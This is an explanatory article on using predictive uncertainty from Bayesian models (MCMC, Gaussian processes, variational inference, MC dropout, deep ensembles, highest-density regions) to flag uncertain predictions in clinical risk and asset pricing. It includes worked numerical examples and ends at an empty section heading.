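# Using predictive uncertainty from Bayesian models to support decisions in medicine and finance

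## Background: what a Bayesian prediction says about its own uncertainty

A Bayesian model predicts a range of plausible values, each with a probability, instead of a single number. The value may be a patient's risk of heart disease, next month's return on a stock, or the chance that a borrower will default. When the range is wide, a hospital or a fund can flag the prediction as too uncertain to use in the ordinary way.

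Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, give a simple case with two patients. They estimated each patient's risk of heart disease from features such as age, sex, cholesterol and blood pressure. The first patient's risk came out at 55% and the second's at 65%, and a doctor who saw only those figures might well treat the two alike. But the researchers also refitted their model 1,000 times, each time on a dataset redrawn at random from the original, and recorded how far each estimate moved. The standard deviation was 7.6 percentage points for the first patient and 15.3 for the second. If the spreads are roughly bell-shaped, the first patient's risk plausibly lies between 40% and 70%, and the second's anywhere between 35% and 95%. Their suggestion is to flag the second patient as needing more information before a clinical decision. (This refitting method, the bootstrap, is not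 Bayesian, but the spread plays the same role.)

Stock forecasts raise the same problem. Suppose a model forecasts that stocks A and B will each return 1% more than cash next month, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points around the forecast for A and 1.5 points around the forecast for B. A's expected return over cash then plausibly lies between 0.2% and 1.8%, and B's between −1.9% and 3.9%. *The Uncertainty of Machine Learning Predictions in Asset Pricing* (Liao, Neuhierl and colleagues, 2025) points out that research on machine-learning forecasts usually treats the forecast as if it were the true value. An investor who does the same will find A and B equally attractive if they are equally volatile. The paper instead studies an investor who plans for the worst value inside the interval. That investor buys A, because even the worst value is 0.2% more than cash, and takes no position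 in B.

### From a prior to a prediction

A Bayesian model starts with a prior distribution, which gives a probability to each possible value of the model's parameters before any data arrive. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data under each of those values. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the posterior distribution. With θ for the parameters and D for the data:

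p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) × p(θ) / p(D)

In an invented example, a clinic wants to estimate the share θ of its patients who will have a side effect from a drug. Its prior is a Beta(a, b) distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose height is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1). If s patients have the side effect and f do not, the likelihood is proportional to θ^s × (1−θ)^f. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the shape of another Beta distribution, Beta(a+s, b+f), so the clinic can update its prior by adding s to a and f to b. The clinic starts from Beta(3, 7), which carries about as much weight as ten earlier patients, three of whom had the side effect.

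| Patients observed | With the side effect | Distribution of θ | Mean | Central 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prior only) | – | Beta(3, 7) | 30% | 7% to 60% |
| 10 | 3 | Beta(6, 14) | 30% | 13% to 51% |
| 100 | 30 | Beta(33, 77) | 30% | 22% to 39% |
| 1,000 | 300 | Beta(303, 707) | 30% | 27% to 33% |

The best guess stays the same, but the range around it shrinks from 53 points to 6. A similar pattern appears in real patient data. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, built one model of death within 30 days of a heart attack from 40,830 patients, and another from a random 500 of them. The model built from 500 patients gave far wider intervals for the same people. It put one person's risk at 24%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%.

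To predict a new case, the model averages over the posterior, giving more weight to the more probable parameter values. The result is the predictive distribution (y is the new outcome and x is what the model knows about the case):

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Few models have an updating rule as tidy as the Beta's, and most need approximations for both formulas.

Averaging over plausible equations, rather than using only the best-fitting one, can change a decision. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 5% or more. The best-fitting equation gives a risk of 5.1%, but the average over plausible equations is 4.7%, so he would not choose a biopsy.

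In the clinic's case, though, averaging gives the next patient a 30% chance of the side effect in every row of the table. For a single yes-or-no outcome the predictive distribution is identical after 10 patients and after 1,000, so the warning has to come from the spread of θ. (For the next 20 patients taken together, the difference does show: the expected number of side effects is 6 either way, but its standard deviation is 2.8 after 10 patients and 2.1 after 1,000.)

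A doctor who must either treat or not treat today, and who wants the best result on average, needs only the 30%. This is the best argument for ignoring the spread. The spread matters when the doctor has other options, such as ordering a test, asking a colleague or waiting. Riley and colleagues make a similar point, that doctors can use the estimate to choose for now, and the uncertainty around it to judge how strong the evidence for that choice is and whether to look for more.

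### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge and could be reduced by more data, whereas aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome and would remain even with more data of the same kind. In the clinic's case, the variance of the next patient's outcome splits exactly into these two parts. With a side effect counted as 1 and its absence as 0, that variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. After 10 patients, 0.01 of it is epistemic (the variance of θ) and 0.20 is aleatoric (the average of θ × (1−θ)). After 1,000 patients, the epistemic part has fallen to 0.0002.

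Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty call for different actions. Where epistemic uncertainty is large, Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, recommend collecting more data on the kinds of case that were sparse in training. Where aleatoric uncertainty is large, they recommend a different source of data, such as a more reliable clinical test. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds, also notes that measuring additional features can lower aleatoric uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is commonly called "irreducible", which is accurate only for a given set of inputs. New training data will not arrive in time to help the current patient, for whom Kompa and colleagues suggest extra laboratory values or a second look by a physician.

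Most of the uncertainty in stock returns is noise. *Empirical Asset Pricing via Ensemble Gaussian Process Regression* (Filipović and Pasricha, 2022) forecasts monthly returns on US stocks with a Bayesian method that puts a prior on whole functions instead of on a few parameters. The method splits the variance of a return into an epistemic part and a noise part. The model beat its linear benchmarks, but its squared errors were only 0.78% smaller than those from forecasting zero for every stock in every month. An investor cannot remove most of the uncertainty in returns through further study and has to manage it by spreading money over many stocks.

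Epistemic uncertainty also includes more than a posterior usually measures. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, divide it into three parts: estimation uncertainty, from a limited sample; model uncertainty, from choices such as regression or decision trees; and applicability uncertainty, from differences in how hospitals measure things and whom they treat. They trained 59,400 models of ovarian cancer risk and applied them to the same 100 patients. When only the sample varied, the 95% range of a patient's estimated risk averaged 22 percentage points with 400 training patients and 4 points with 10,000. When the modelling choices and the hospitals varied too, the range still averaged 39 points with 10,000 training patients. The posterior of one fixed model, fitted to one hospital's data, captures only the estimation part,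 so its interval can be narrow even when a patient's risk is much less certain.

Some researchers would drop the two-way split. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that people use the two words for at least half a dozen different quantities, and that the usual formulas only estimate, sometimes badly, how much uncertainty more data would remove and how much would remain. The clinic's numbers are a mild example, since the supposedly irreducible part rose from 0.20 to 0.2098 between 10 patients and 1,000, although the drug had not changed. The paper instead starts with the decision and the consequences of getting it wrong, and defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. With squared-error loss, this is the variance. The split is still a useful guide to what to do next, but the paper's objection is a good reason not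 to treat the two numbers as physical measurements.

### Credible, confidence and prediction intervals

A credible interval is a range that holds a stated share of the posterior probability. The ranges in the clinic's table are 95% credible intervals: given the prior and the data, θ has a 95% probability of lying inside. (Many ranges satisfy this, and the smallest set of values that does is the highest-density region.)

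A confidence interval carries a different guarantee, which is that the procedure used to compute it would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. That guarantee applies to the procedure, not to any single interval. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with a deliberately trivial procedure. It takes two observations and reports an interval containing every number if the first is larger, and an empty interval otherwise. Half of these intervals contain the true value, so this is a valid 50% confidence procedure, yet anyone looking at a particular interval knows for certain whether it contains the true value.

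Few people correctly distinguish confidence intervals from credible intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistical results. In one of them, only about 2% of 562 Dutch students and researchers recognised that six statements about a confidence interval were all false, including the statement that the true mean had a 95% probability of lying inside it. Papers on Bayesian prediction add to the confusion by often calling a credible interval a "confidence interval", as Filipović and Pasricha do. Bhatt and colleagues think the two are almost always interchangeable in practice. They are indeed often numerically close when there is plenty of data and the prior is weak, but they guarantee different things, so a reader still needs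 to know which one is being reported.

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome itself, and not only its average. For a continuous outcome, *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, a paper on clinical prediction models, gives the approximate formula

ŷ ± t × √(Var(ŷ) + σ²)

where ŷ is the prediction, Var(ŷ) its epistemic variance, σ² the variance of the noise, and t a multiplier close to 2 for a 95% interval in a large sample. However large the sample, σ² stays, so the interval never shrinks to nothing.

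The choice of interval for triggering the flag matters a good deal. If stocks A and B both have monthly noise of 10 percentage points, their 95% prediction intervals run from −18.6% to 20.6% and from −18.8% to 20.8%. These are almost identical, even though the intervals for the two stocks' expected returns were clearly different.

### What has to be true for a flag to help

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities and interval levels match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% should turn out to have the disease. Coverage is the share of cases in which an interval contains the true value, so 95% intervals should have coverage close to 95%. Bayesian methods do not guarantee calibration or accurate coverage in practice, because the probabilities depend on the prior and the model, and either can be wrong.

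For a flag to help, three claims must all hold:

1. The interval is right, in that its coverage matches its stated level.
2. Wide intervals mark the bad predictions.
3. The person or system that receives the flag acts better because of it.

Bhatt and colleagues explain the problems caused by intervals that are too wide or too narrow. Suppose a system should call a doctor whenever its chance of error exceeds 5%. Overstating its uncertainty wastes the doctor's time on cases the system had right, while understating its uncertainty means that patients get unnecessary treatment or miss treatment they need.

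A model that gives every patient the population's average risk is perfectly calibrated, but its uncertainty is the same for everyone, so it can't help tell patients apart. Allena (2021), in *Three Essays on Estimation Uncertainty*, shows what an investor gains when uncertainty does vary with the likely error. Suppose the true expected returns of two stocks differ by half a percentage point a month, and the investor buys the one with the higher forecast and bets against the other. If the forecasts are unbiased and independent, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.25 points, Allena's formula implies that the investor picks the right stock 92% of the time and earns an average of 0.42 points a month. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the investor picks the right stock 64% of the time and earns an average of 0.14 points a month.

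The condition that forecasts are unbiased matters because the standard error measures only their variance. Allena splits a forecast's expected squared error into squared bias, variance and noise. In a flexible model such as a neural network, variance tends to dominate, so the least certain forecasts are also the least accurate. In a simple model, bias can dominate, and a forecast with a small standard error may still be badly wrong.

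It is harder to settle whether people act better, because that depends on who receives the flag and what else they can do. Bhatt and colleagues imagine doctors who override the model every time because its 95% intervals are so wide that many healthy patients might have early breast cancer. Riley and colleagues imagine two men who each have an estimated prostate cancer risk of 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might reasonably decline a biopsy, while a healthy man of 40 might worry about the 10% and ask for more tests. Recorded data can show whether an interval contained the true value and whether wide intervals went with large errors, but an experiment with people is needed to find out whether doctors and patients choose better when they see the interval.

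## How the models produce a range of predictions

Most models have no updating rule as simple as the clinic's, because nobody can work out the integral over all possible parameter values. Most software instead finds a limited number of plausible parameter settings, makes a prediction with each one, and measures how far the predictions differ. The methods differ mainly in how they find those settings and how much computation the search takes.

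### From sampled models to a mean and a variance

Suppose T sampled models give a patient the risks p₁ to p_T. Ruhe, Cinà and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Modelling in Practice*, a study of intensive-care patients, use the average as the prediction and the variance around it as the uncertainty:

p̄ = (1/T) × Σ p_t

V = (1/T) × Σ (p_t − p̄)²

V is the epistemic part of the total variance. As *Which Model to Trust* (2021) notes, it vanishes when all the sampled models agree. The aleatoric part is the average of the noise that each model expects. For an outcome such as a stock return, where model t predicts a mean μ_t and a noise variance σ_t², the split is:

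total variance = (1/T) × Σ (μ_t − μ̄)² [epistemic] + (1/T) × Σ σ_t² [aleatoric]

For a yes-or-no outcome, p_t replaces μ_t, and p_t × (1−p_t) replaces σ_t². The total variance then always equals p̄ × (1−p̄).

Here are five sampled risks for an invented patient, Anna, and five for another, Ben:

| Patient | Sampled risks | Mean | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 12%, 18%, 22%, 30%, 43% | 25% | 0.0115 | 0.1760 | 0.1875 |
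| Ben | 23%, 24%, 25%, 26%, 27% | 25% | 0.0002 | 0.1873 | 0.1875 |

The standard deviation of the sampled risks is 10.7 percentage points for Anna and 1.4 for Ben. As in the clinic's case, their total variances are the same, so a flag based on the total would not distinguish them. Even for Anna, the epistemic part is only 6% of the total.

Five samples give only a rough estimate of the spread. Dividing by four instead of five, the usual correction for small samples, raises Anna's standard deviation to 12 points.

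### Markov chain Monte Carlo

A Bayesian regression for an outcome such as death within 30 days needs a table of past patients, a likelihood, and a prior for the coefficients. Markov chain Monte Carlo turns these into a long list of coefficient settings, in which probable settings turn up often and improbable ones rarely. The simplest version, the Metropolis algorithm, repeats three steps:

1. Propose a random setting θ′ near the current setting θ.
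2. Compute r = [p(D | θ′) × p(θ′)] / [p(D | θ) × p(θ)].
3. Move to θ′ with probability r (or with certainty if r is above 1). Otherwise stay at θ and record it again.

The ratio r divides one posterior probability by another, so p(D), which nobody can compute, cancels out. For example, the clinic's posterior after ten patients is proportional to θ⁵ × (1−θ)¹³. A chain at 30% accepts a move to 35% with probability 0.82, but a move to 60% with probability 0.02. After discarding the early steps, the analyst puts each recorded setting into the regression and gets thousands of risk estimates for the same patient.

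Random proposals waste a lot of computation when there are many parameters. Hybrid Monte Carlo, also called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, treats the current setting like a ball, gives it a random push, and uses the slope of the posterior to guide it through a series of small steps. It then accepts or rejects the ball's final position. Mbuvha, Boulkaibet and Marwala (2019), in *Automatic Relevance Determination Bayesian Neural Networks for Credit Card Default Modelling*, applied it to 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card records with 23 features each, using a network with five hidden units and therefore only 126 weights.

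With a standard prior, the network had an AUROC of 0.708, which is the chance that it ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter. When each input had its own prior, so that the model could shrink the weights of irrelevant inputs, the AUROC rose to 0.778. A method that needs less computation, which replaces the posterior with a bell curve around its peak, reached 0.775 with the same kind of prior. The choice of prior therefore affected the ranking of borrowers far more than the choice of method did. The comparison doesn't show which method gives better ranges of predictions.

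The chain's main advantage is that, given enough time, it samples from the exact posterior of the chosen model. But every small step needs a slope computed from all the training data, so drawing 2,000 samples with 50 steps each takes 100,000 passes through the dataset.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process, the kind of model that Filipović and Pasricha used for stock returns, has a prior on the whole function that links inputs to outcomes. The analyst supplies the training data, a noise variance σ², and a kernel, which is a formula for how closely two cases' outcomes should resemble each other, given their inputs. For a new case x\*, the method then has an exact answer:

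mean = k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k\*

K holds the kernel values between the training cases, k\* holds those between the new case and each training case, y holds the observed outcomes, and I is the identity matrix. The variance is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, and adding σ² gives the variance of the outcome itself.

With a single training case, a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.1 and the common bell-shaped kernel, the standard deviation is 0.30 at the training case and 0.82 one length scale (the kernel's unit of distance) away. At three length scales it is back to 1.00, the same as with no data.

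The variance formula does not include the observed outcomes. The range widens because the new case is far from the training cases, not because earlier predictions were poor. The outcomes affect the range only indirectly, when the analyst uses them to tune the kernel and the noise.

Most of the computing time goes to inverting K, which has a row and a column for every training case. Doubling the number of cases makes the standard calculation take about eight times as long.

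### Variational inference

Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, q, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. It does so by maximising the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q ‖ p(θ)) = log p(D) − KL(q ‖ p(θ | D))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is never negative. The software can estimate the middle expression without the posterior. Its value rises when the settings fit the data better and falls as q moves away from the prior. In the expression on the right, log p(D) does not depend on q, so raising the bound also brings q closer to the posterior.

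Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, adapted this idea to ordinary network training and called the result Bayes by Backprop. Each weight has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single value. A training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random number ε from a standard normal distribution for each weight.
2. Set the weight to w = μ + σ × ε.
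3. Compute the cost, log q(w) − log p(w) − log p(D | w).
4. Adjust μ and σ in the direction that lowers the cost, using the same slopes (gradients) that ordinary training computes.

After training, the user draws T sets of weights from q and applies the formulas for the mean and variance. The network has twice as many parameters as an ordinary one and takes longer to train, but for a large network this still takes far less computation than running a Markov chain.

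The resulting posterior is cruder because the usual q gives each weight its own bell curve and ignores how the weights depend on one another, which tends to make the ranges too narrow. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, doubt that such simple families of distributions usually contain a good approximation.

### Monte Carlo dropout

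Dropout began as a way to stop neural networks from memorising their training data. It switches off a random share of the units at each training step, and normally all the units are on when the network makes predictions. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed switching units off during prediction too. The user runs the same case through the network T times, with different units off each time. The prediction is the average of the T outputs, and the predictive variance is the variance of those outputs plus a noise term.

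Gal and Ghahramani showed that dropout training can count as a form of variational inference, with a q in which each unit's weights either keep their trained values or become zero. The method is popular because it works without retraining on any network that already uses dropout, and the T runs can be done in parallel.

The main objection to dropout is that the spread of its predictions need not shrink as the data grow. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for a dataset in which every record appears many times. Training minimises the average error per record plus a penalty on the weights. If every record appears 100 times, the average stays the same, so training arrives at the same weights and the dropout runs have the same spread. An exact posterior, like the clinic's, would narrow. They admit the example is "somewhat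 contrived".

*Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) calculates the spread of predictions for a simple network with one linear layer. The spread depends on the dropout rate, the number of units and the size of the predicted value, but not on the number of training records or the noise in them. With 100 units and a dropout rate of 20%, the standard deviation is about 5% of the predicted value.

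The best reply is to let the dropout rate depend on the data. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) had the network learn the rate. Their training objective includes a term that pulls the rate towards 50%, but less strongly as the amount of data grows. They tested the method on points scattered around a straight line. With 10 points, the learned rates were near 50% in every layer, and with 10,000 they were between 20% and 40%. The epistemic uncertainty also fell, and the estimated noise approached its true value.

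This answers the claim that dropout ranges can never shrink, but does not show that they shrink by the right amount. Gal and colleagues themselves note that the dropout rate should fall to zero with unlimited data. Osband and colleagues object that the method does not guarantee how fast the approximation improves or how close it comes to exact Bayesian inference. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) calls the method "essentially non-Bayesian" because its approximate posterior fits the original model's posterior so poorly.

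To flag unfamiliar cases, the range of predictions must also widen for them. *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) compared a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network sampled by Markov chain Monte Carlo, and a dropout network on an invented curve, using 15, 50 and 150 training points with a gap in the middle. The Gaussian process and the sampled network gave wider intervals inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the dropout network's intervals were about the same width everywhere.

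These were small networks with a fixed dropout rate of 15%, and Djupskås and colleagues call for more experiments before anyone rejects the method. In Gal and Ghahramani's own test, on atmospheric carbon dioxide records, the dropout ranges did widen far from the data. Because these results differ, a hospital that uses dropout to spot unfamiliar patients should test whether its own network's ranges widen for patients unlike those in the training data.

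### Deep ensembles

Djupskås and colleagues also found that combining several dropout networks, each trained from a different random start, restored most of the missing width in the range of predictions. The networks' predictions were similar where there were data and differed in the gap in the data.

A deep ensemble relies only on this disagreement. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend training five networks, each with different random starting weights and a different random order of records. They trained every network on the full dataset because bootstrapping, which leaves each network with only about 63% of the distinct records, made the results worse. For a numerical outcome, each network gives a mean and a noise variance, and the split into epistemic and aleatoric parts applies with T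 = 5. Five networks need five times as much training and storage as one.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian methods because they use no prior or posterior, but others consider ensembles approximately Bayesian. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues that ensembles can approximate the Bayesian average better than some explicitly Bayesian methods, because separately trained networks reach different regions of good weights. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) sets out assumptions under which an ensemble is a form of approximate Bayesian inference.

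Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) make the strongest claim in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, that the averaging is exactly Bayesian. Suppose a prior puts all its probability on settings that fit the training data equally well. The data then don't change the probabilities of those settings, so the posterior equals the prior. If the settings are the five trained networks, and each fits as well as any network could, then averaging the five is exact Bayesian averaging.

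The mathematics is sound, but the prior comes from the same data that it is supposed to precede. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes, and Blundell and colleagues note that its validity is much debated. In their method, learning the prior from the data made the results worse. A prior on exactly five networks also rules out every other network in advance, which is a strange assumption. So users learn little about how good an ensemble's range is from the label "Bayesian".

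A more practical problem is that all five networks may agree without enough data to justify it. Osband and colleagues point out that an ensemble trained only on zeros may learn to predict zero everywhere. If no patient under 30 in a hospital's records had a stroke, five networks might all give a 20-year-old with alarming symptoms a risk near zero. To prevent this, they add a different random function to each network and keep it fixed during training. The networks learn to cancel these functions where there are data, but elsewhere the functions make the predictions differ.

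### Why the choice depends on the task

An exact method is computationally feasible for a dataset with a few hundred patients and a few dozen columns. Markov chain Monte Carlo suits a regression whose coefficients doctors want to interpret. It also makes full use of a prior based on earlier studies, which matters most when data are scarce. A Gaussian process suits a small dataset in which the shape of the relationship between the inputs and the outcome is unknown.

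Researchers turn to approximations for larger datasets. Ruhe and colleagues worked with a database of 46,520 intensive-care patients and chose Bayes by Backprop over dropout, partly because critics object that dropout's spread of predictions does not shrink with more data, and partly because tuning the dropout rates of a deep network is impractical.

Networks that read medical images often have millions of weights, so Markov chains are impractical and even Bayes by Backprop requires a lot of computation. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes dropout as practical because it doesn't require redesigning the network, but criticises the rigid pattern of uncertainty that a fixed dropout rate imposes. An ensemble is the natural alternative for a hospital that has the resources to train and store several networks.

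Panels of stock returns are long, noisy and always growing. A panel of 3,000 stocks over 40 years has 1.44 million monthly rows. A single Gaussian process fitted to all of them would need a matrix with about two trillion entries, or some 17 terabytes of memory. Filipović and Pasricha avoid this by combining many smaller Gaussian processes. The relationship between company features and returns also drifts, so investors refit their models regularly. Refitting an ensemble of five networks every year for 30 years means 150 rounds of training. Stocks also move together, so 3,000 returns from the same month carry much less information than 3,000 independent observations. If a model ignores this, its predicted ranges will be too narrow, whichever method produces them.

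### Dropout in clinical language models

Researchers have applied the same approximations to language models that answer medical questions. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2025), in *MedBayes-Lite*, add three stages to an existing model without retraining it:

1. Run each question through the model 15 times with 20% dropout, and average the probabilities of the possible answers.
2. Rescale the averaged probabilities with a single number, the temperature, chosen on separate questions so that stated confidence matches accuracy.
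3. Compute a confidence score, and pass the question to a person if the score is below a threshold.

The score is C = 1 − H/log K, where K is the number of possible answers and H = −Σ p_k log p_k is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over those answers. C is 1 when one answer has all the probability and 0 when all the answers are equally likely. The formula uses only the averaged probabilities, so it does not measure how much the runs disagree, and Anna and Ben would both score 0.19.

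The main tests used multiple-choice questions from medical exams. PubMedBERT, a fairly small language model trained on medical text, was badly overconfident on 3,683 questions from Indian entrance exams. Its confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 25.5 percentage points. MedBayes-Lite cut this gap to 2.3 points. With the threshold at 0.7, accuracy on the questions the system answered rose from 57% to 82%, but the share it answered fell from 54% to 10%.

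Hossain and colleagues also counted "harmful" errors, which were wrong answers given with a confidence of at least 0.8 on questions that keyword rules marked as high-severity. These fell from 5.6% to 0.3%. When they switched the model to 973 questions in the style of the US licensing exam, harmful errors fell from 21.3% to 0.2%. But a system can reach such figures by rarely answering. With another model, BioBERT, MedBayes-Lite made no harmful errors on the US questions, but at the 0.7 threshold it answered only 0.2% of them and got 14% of those right.

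Dropout itself added little. Rescaling alone, without repeated runs, cut PubMedBERT's calibration gap on the Indian questions to 8.1 points. MedBayes-Lite was also no better than the original model at ranking its answers from most to least reliable, whereas ensembles were better at this on a different set of questions. When the researchers altered numbers in the questions, such as laboratory values, the model's average confidence barely changed, so a doctor could not count on a flag to catch a mistyped potassium level.

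Their measurements on a similar model, Bio_ClinicalBERT, show what each method costs to run:

| Version | Weights | Time per prediction | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 108 million | 32 ms | 0.43 GB |
| Dropout, 10 runs | 108 million | 60 ms | 0.43 GB |
| Dropout, 50 runs | 108 million | 299 ms | 0.43 GB |
| Ensemble of five | 541 million | 31 ms | 2.85 GB |

Dropout costs time and an ensemble costs memory. (The ensemble's speed presumably comes from running the five networks in parallel.)

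Dropout requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots do not have. They can instead ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Hossain and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose chatbot model, on 200 questions about medical research papers. It made harmful errors on 36% of the questions because it often gave the same wrong answer every time. When they instead prompted the model for its confidence, it made harmful errors on 11%.

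## Intervals and highest-density regions

A doctor cannot read 4,000 sampled risks for one patient, so software usually reduces them to a range that holds 95% of the samples. Pereyra (2016), in *Maximum-a-posteriori estimation with Bayesian confidence regions*, points out that infinitely many ranges meet this condition. The two in common use are the equal-tailed interval, which leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end, and the highest-density region, which is the smallest set of values that holds 95%. They are identical for a bell curve but can differ a lot when the distribution is lopsided or has two peaks. Either can summarise sampled risks or sampled outcomes, such as next year's bond price.

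### From samples to a range

With 4,000 samples, the equal-tailed 95% interval takes three steps:

1. Sort the samples from lowest to highest.
2. Discard the lowest 100 and the highest 100.
3. Report the lowest and highest of the remaining 3,800.

If the distribution has a single peak, the highest-density region is almost as easy to find. The sorted list contains 201 runs of 3,800 neighbouring samples (the 1st to the 3,800th, the 2nd to the 3,801st, and so on), and the software picks the narrowest.

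A distribution with several peaks needs a more general method:

1. Smooth the samples into a density curve, f(x) = (1/nh) × Σ K((x − x_i)/h), where n is the number of samples, K is a small bump centred on each sample x_i, and h, the bandwidth, sets the width of the bumps.
2. Compute the height of the curve at each sample.
3. Choose the cutoff c so that 95% of the samples have a height of at least c.
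4. Keep every value of x where f(x) ≥ c, and report the endpoints of each separate piece.

O'Neill (2022), in *Computing highest density regions for continuous univariate distributions with known probability functions*, proves that keeping the values whose density is at least a cutoff c gives the smallest possible region for the probability it contains. Every value outside the region has a lower density than every value inside, so swapping a strip inside for an equally wide strip outside reduces the region's probability.

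The estimated region depends on the bandwidth. A large bandwidth can merge two peaks, and a small one can turn chance clusters of samples into separate pieces of the region. Hyndman's R function *hdr.den* chooses the bandwidth automatically, using a method from *Asymptotics and optimal bandwidth selection for highest density region estimation* (2010).

When the density has a known formula, the software can find the region without samples. It can adjust the density cutoff until the region holds 95% of the probability, or slide an interval that always holds 95% until it is as narrow as possible. Sliding is usually more accurate, but the programmer has to know the shape of the distribution in advance. O'Neill warns that some packages assume a shape and, when the assumption is wrong, give wrong answers without alerting the user.

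### A skewed clinical risk

Sadatsafavi and Riley (2026), in *Progression to the mean*, give the example of Sam, a 61-year-old who has had a heart attack. They fitted a regression to 500 patients, 27 of whom died within 30 days. With a flat prior, which treats all values of the coefficients as equally plausible, the equal-tailed 95% interval for Sam's risk of death ran from 1.1% to 8.5%.

Their method assumes a bell curve for the log-odds of death, log(p / (1−p)), where p is the risk. Sam's interval implies a mean of about −3.42 and a standard deviation of about 0.53. On the risk scale the curve is lopsided, with a peak at 2.4%, a median of 3.2% and a long tail of higher risks. From these figures, the highest-density region runs from 0.8% to 7.4%:

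| | Range of risk | Width | Chance that the risk is lower | Chance that it is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-tailed interval | 1.1% to 8.5% | 7.4 points | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Highest-density region | 0.8% to 7.4% | 6.6 points | 0.4% | 4.6% |

The highest-density region is about a tenth narrower because it leaves out more of the thin upper tail. But a doctor deciding whether to send Sam home worries mainly that Sam's risk is higher than it looks, and the chance that the risk exceeds the top of the range is almost twice as large with the highest-density region.

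A highest-density region also depends on the scale used. Sam's distribution is symmetrical on the log-odds scale, so the highest-density region and the equal-tailed interval are both −4.46 to −2.38. Converting those endpoints to risks gives 1.1% to 8.5%, but calculating the highest-density region directly from the risks gives 0.8% to 7.4%. The results differ because the conversion stretches some parts of the scale more than others, which changes the density (the probability per unit of width). The conversion keeps the values in the same order, so the percentiles and the equal-tailed interval carry over exactly.

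If a hospital flagged every patient whose range included 8%, whether it flagged Sam would depend on the scale. Neither scale is the right one, so anyone who reports a highest-density region should say which scale they used.

### A forecast with two peaks

Suppose a model forecasts next year's price for the bond of a struggling company, with a face value of $100. The company has a 70% chance of recovering, in which case the price will be around $95, with a standard deviation of $3. Otherwise it defaults, and the price will be around $35, with a standard deviation of $5. Here are three 95% ranges for the price:

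| Method | Range |
|---|---|
| Mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations | $23 to $131 |
| Equal-tailed interval | $28 to $100 |
| Highest-density region | $27 to $43, and $88 to $102 |

The equal-tailed interval includes every price from $55 to $80, although the model gives that range a probability of about 1 in 100,000. The bond will almost certainly not even be priced at the mean forecast of $77. The interval around the mean is even worse because its upper end is far above any plausible price. For forecasts like this, *Highest-density forecast regions for nonlinear and non-normal time series models* proposes highest-density regions instead of symmetric intervals.

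The narrowest run of samples is always a single interval, here $29 to $101, so it cannot represent the two separate regions. Those regions are more useful to an investor, who can see that the important question is whether the company will default and can look into whether its banks will extend its loans.

*Highest Probability Density Conformal Regions* (2024) applies highest-density regions to conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past cases to decide how large a region should be. These regions can consist of separate pieces. In the paper's tests, they did as well as competing methods' regions when the outcome's distribution had one peak, and much better when it had several.

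But a highest-density region can leave out a disaster. If the chance of default is 4% instead of 30%, the 95% region is a single interval from $87 to $103, which excludes all the default prices. The equal-tailed interval, from $37 to $101, includes some of them. At a 2% chance of default, neither range includes any. A lender should therefore look at the probability of default itself as well as a 95% range.

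The total length of the region is also a poor guide to risk. In the original example, the two pieces add up to about $30. A bell curve with a standard deviation of $10 has a 95% range $39 wide, so it would look less certain even though the bondholder's possible loss would be much smaller.

### Yes-or-no outcomes and sets of diagnoses

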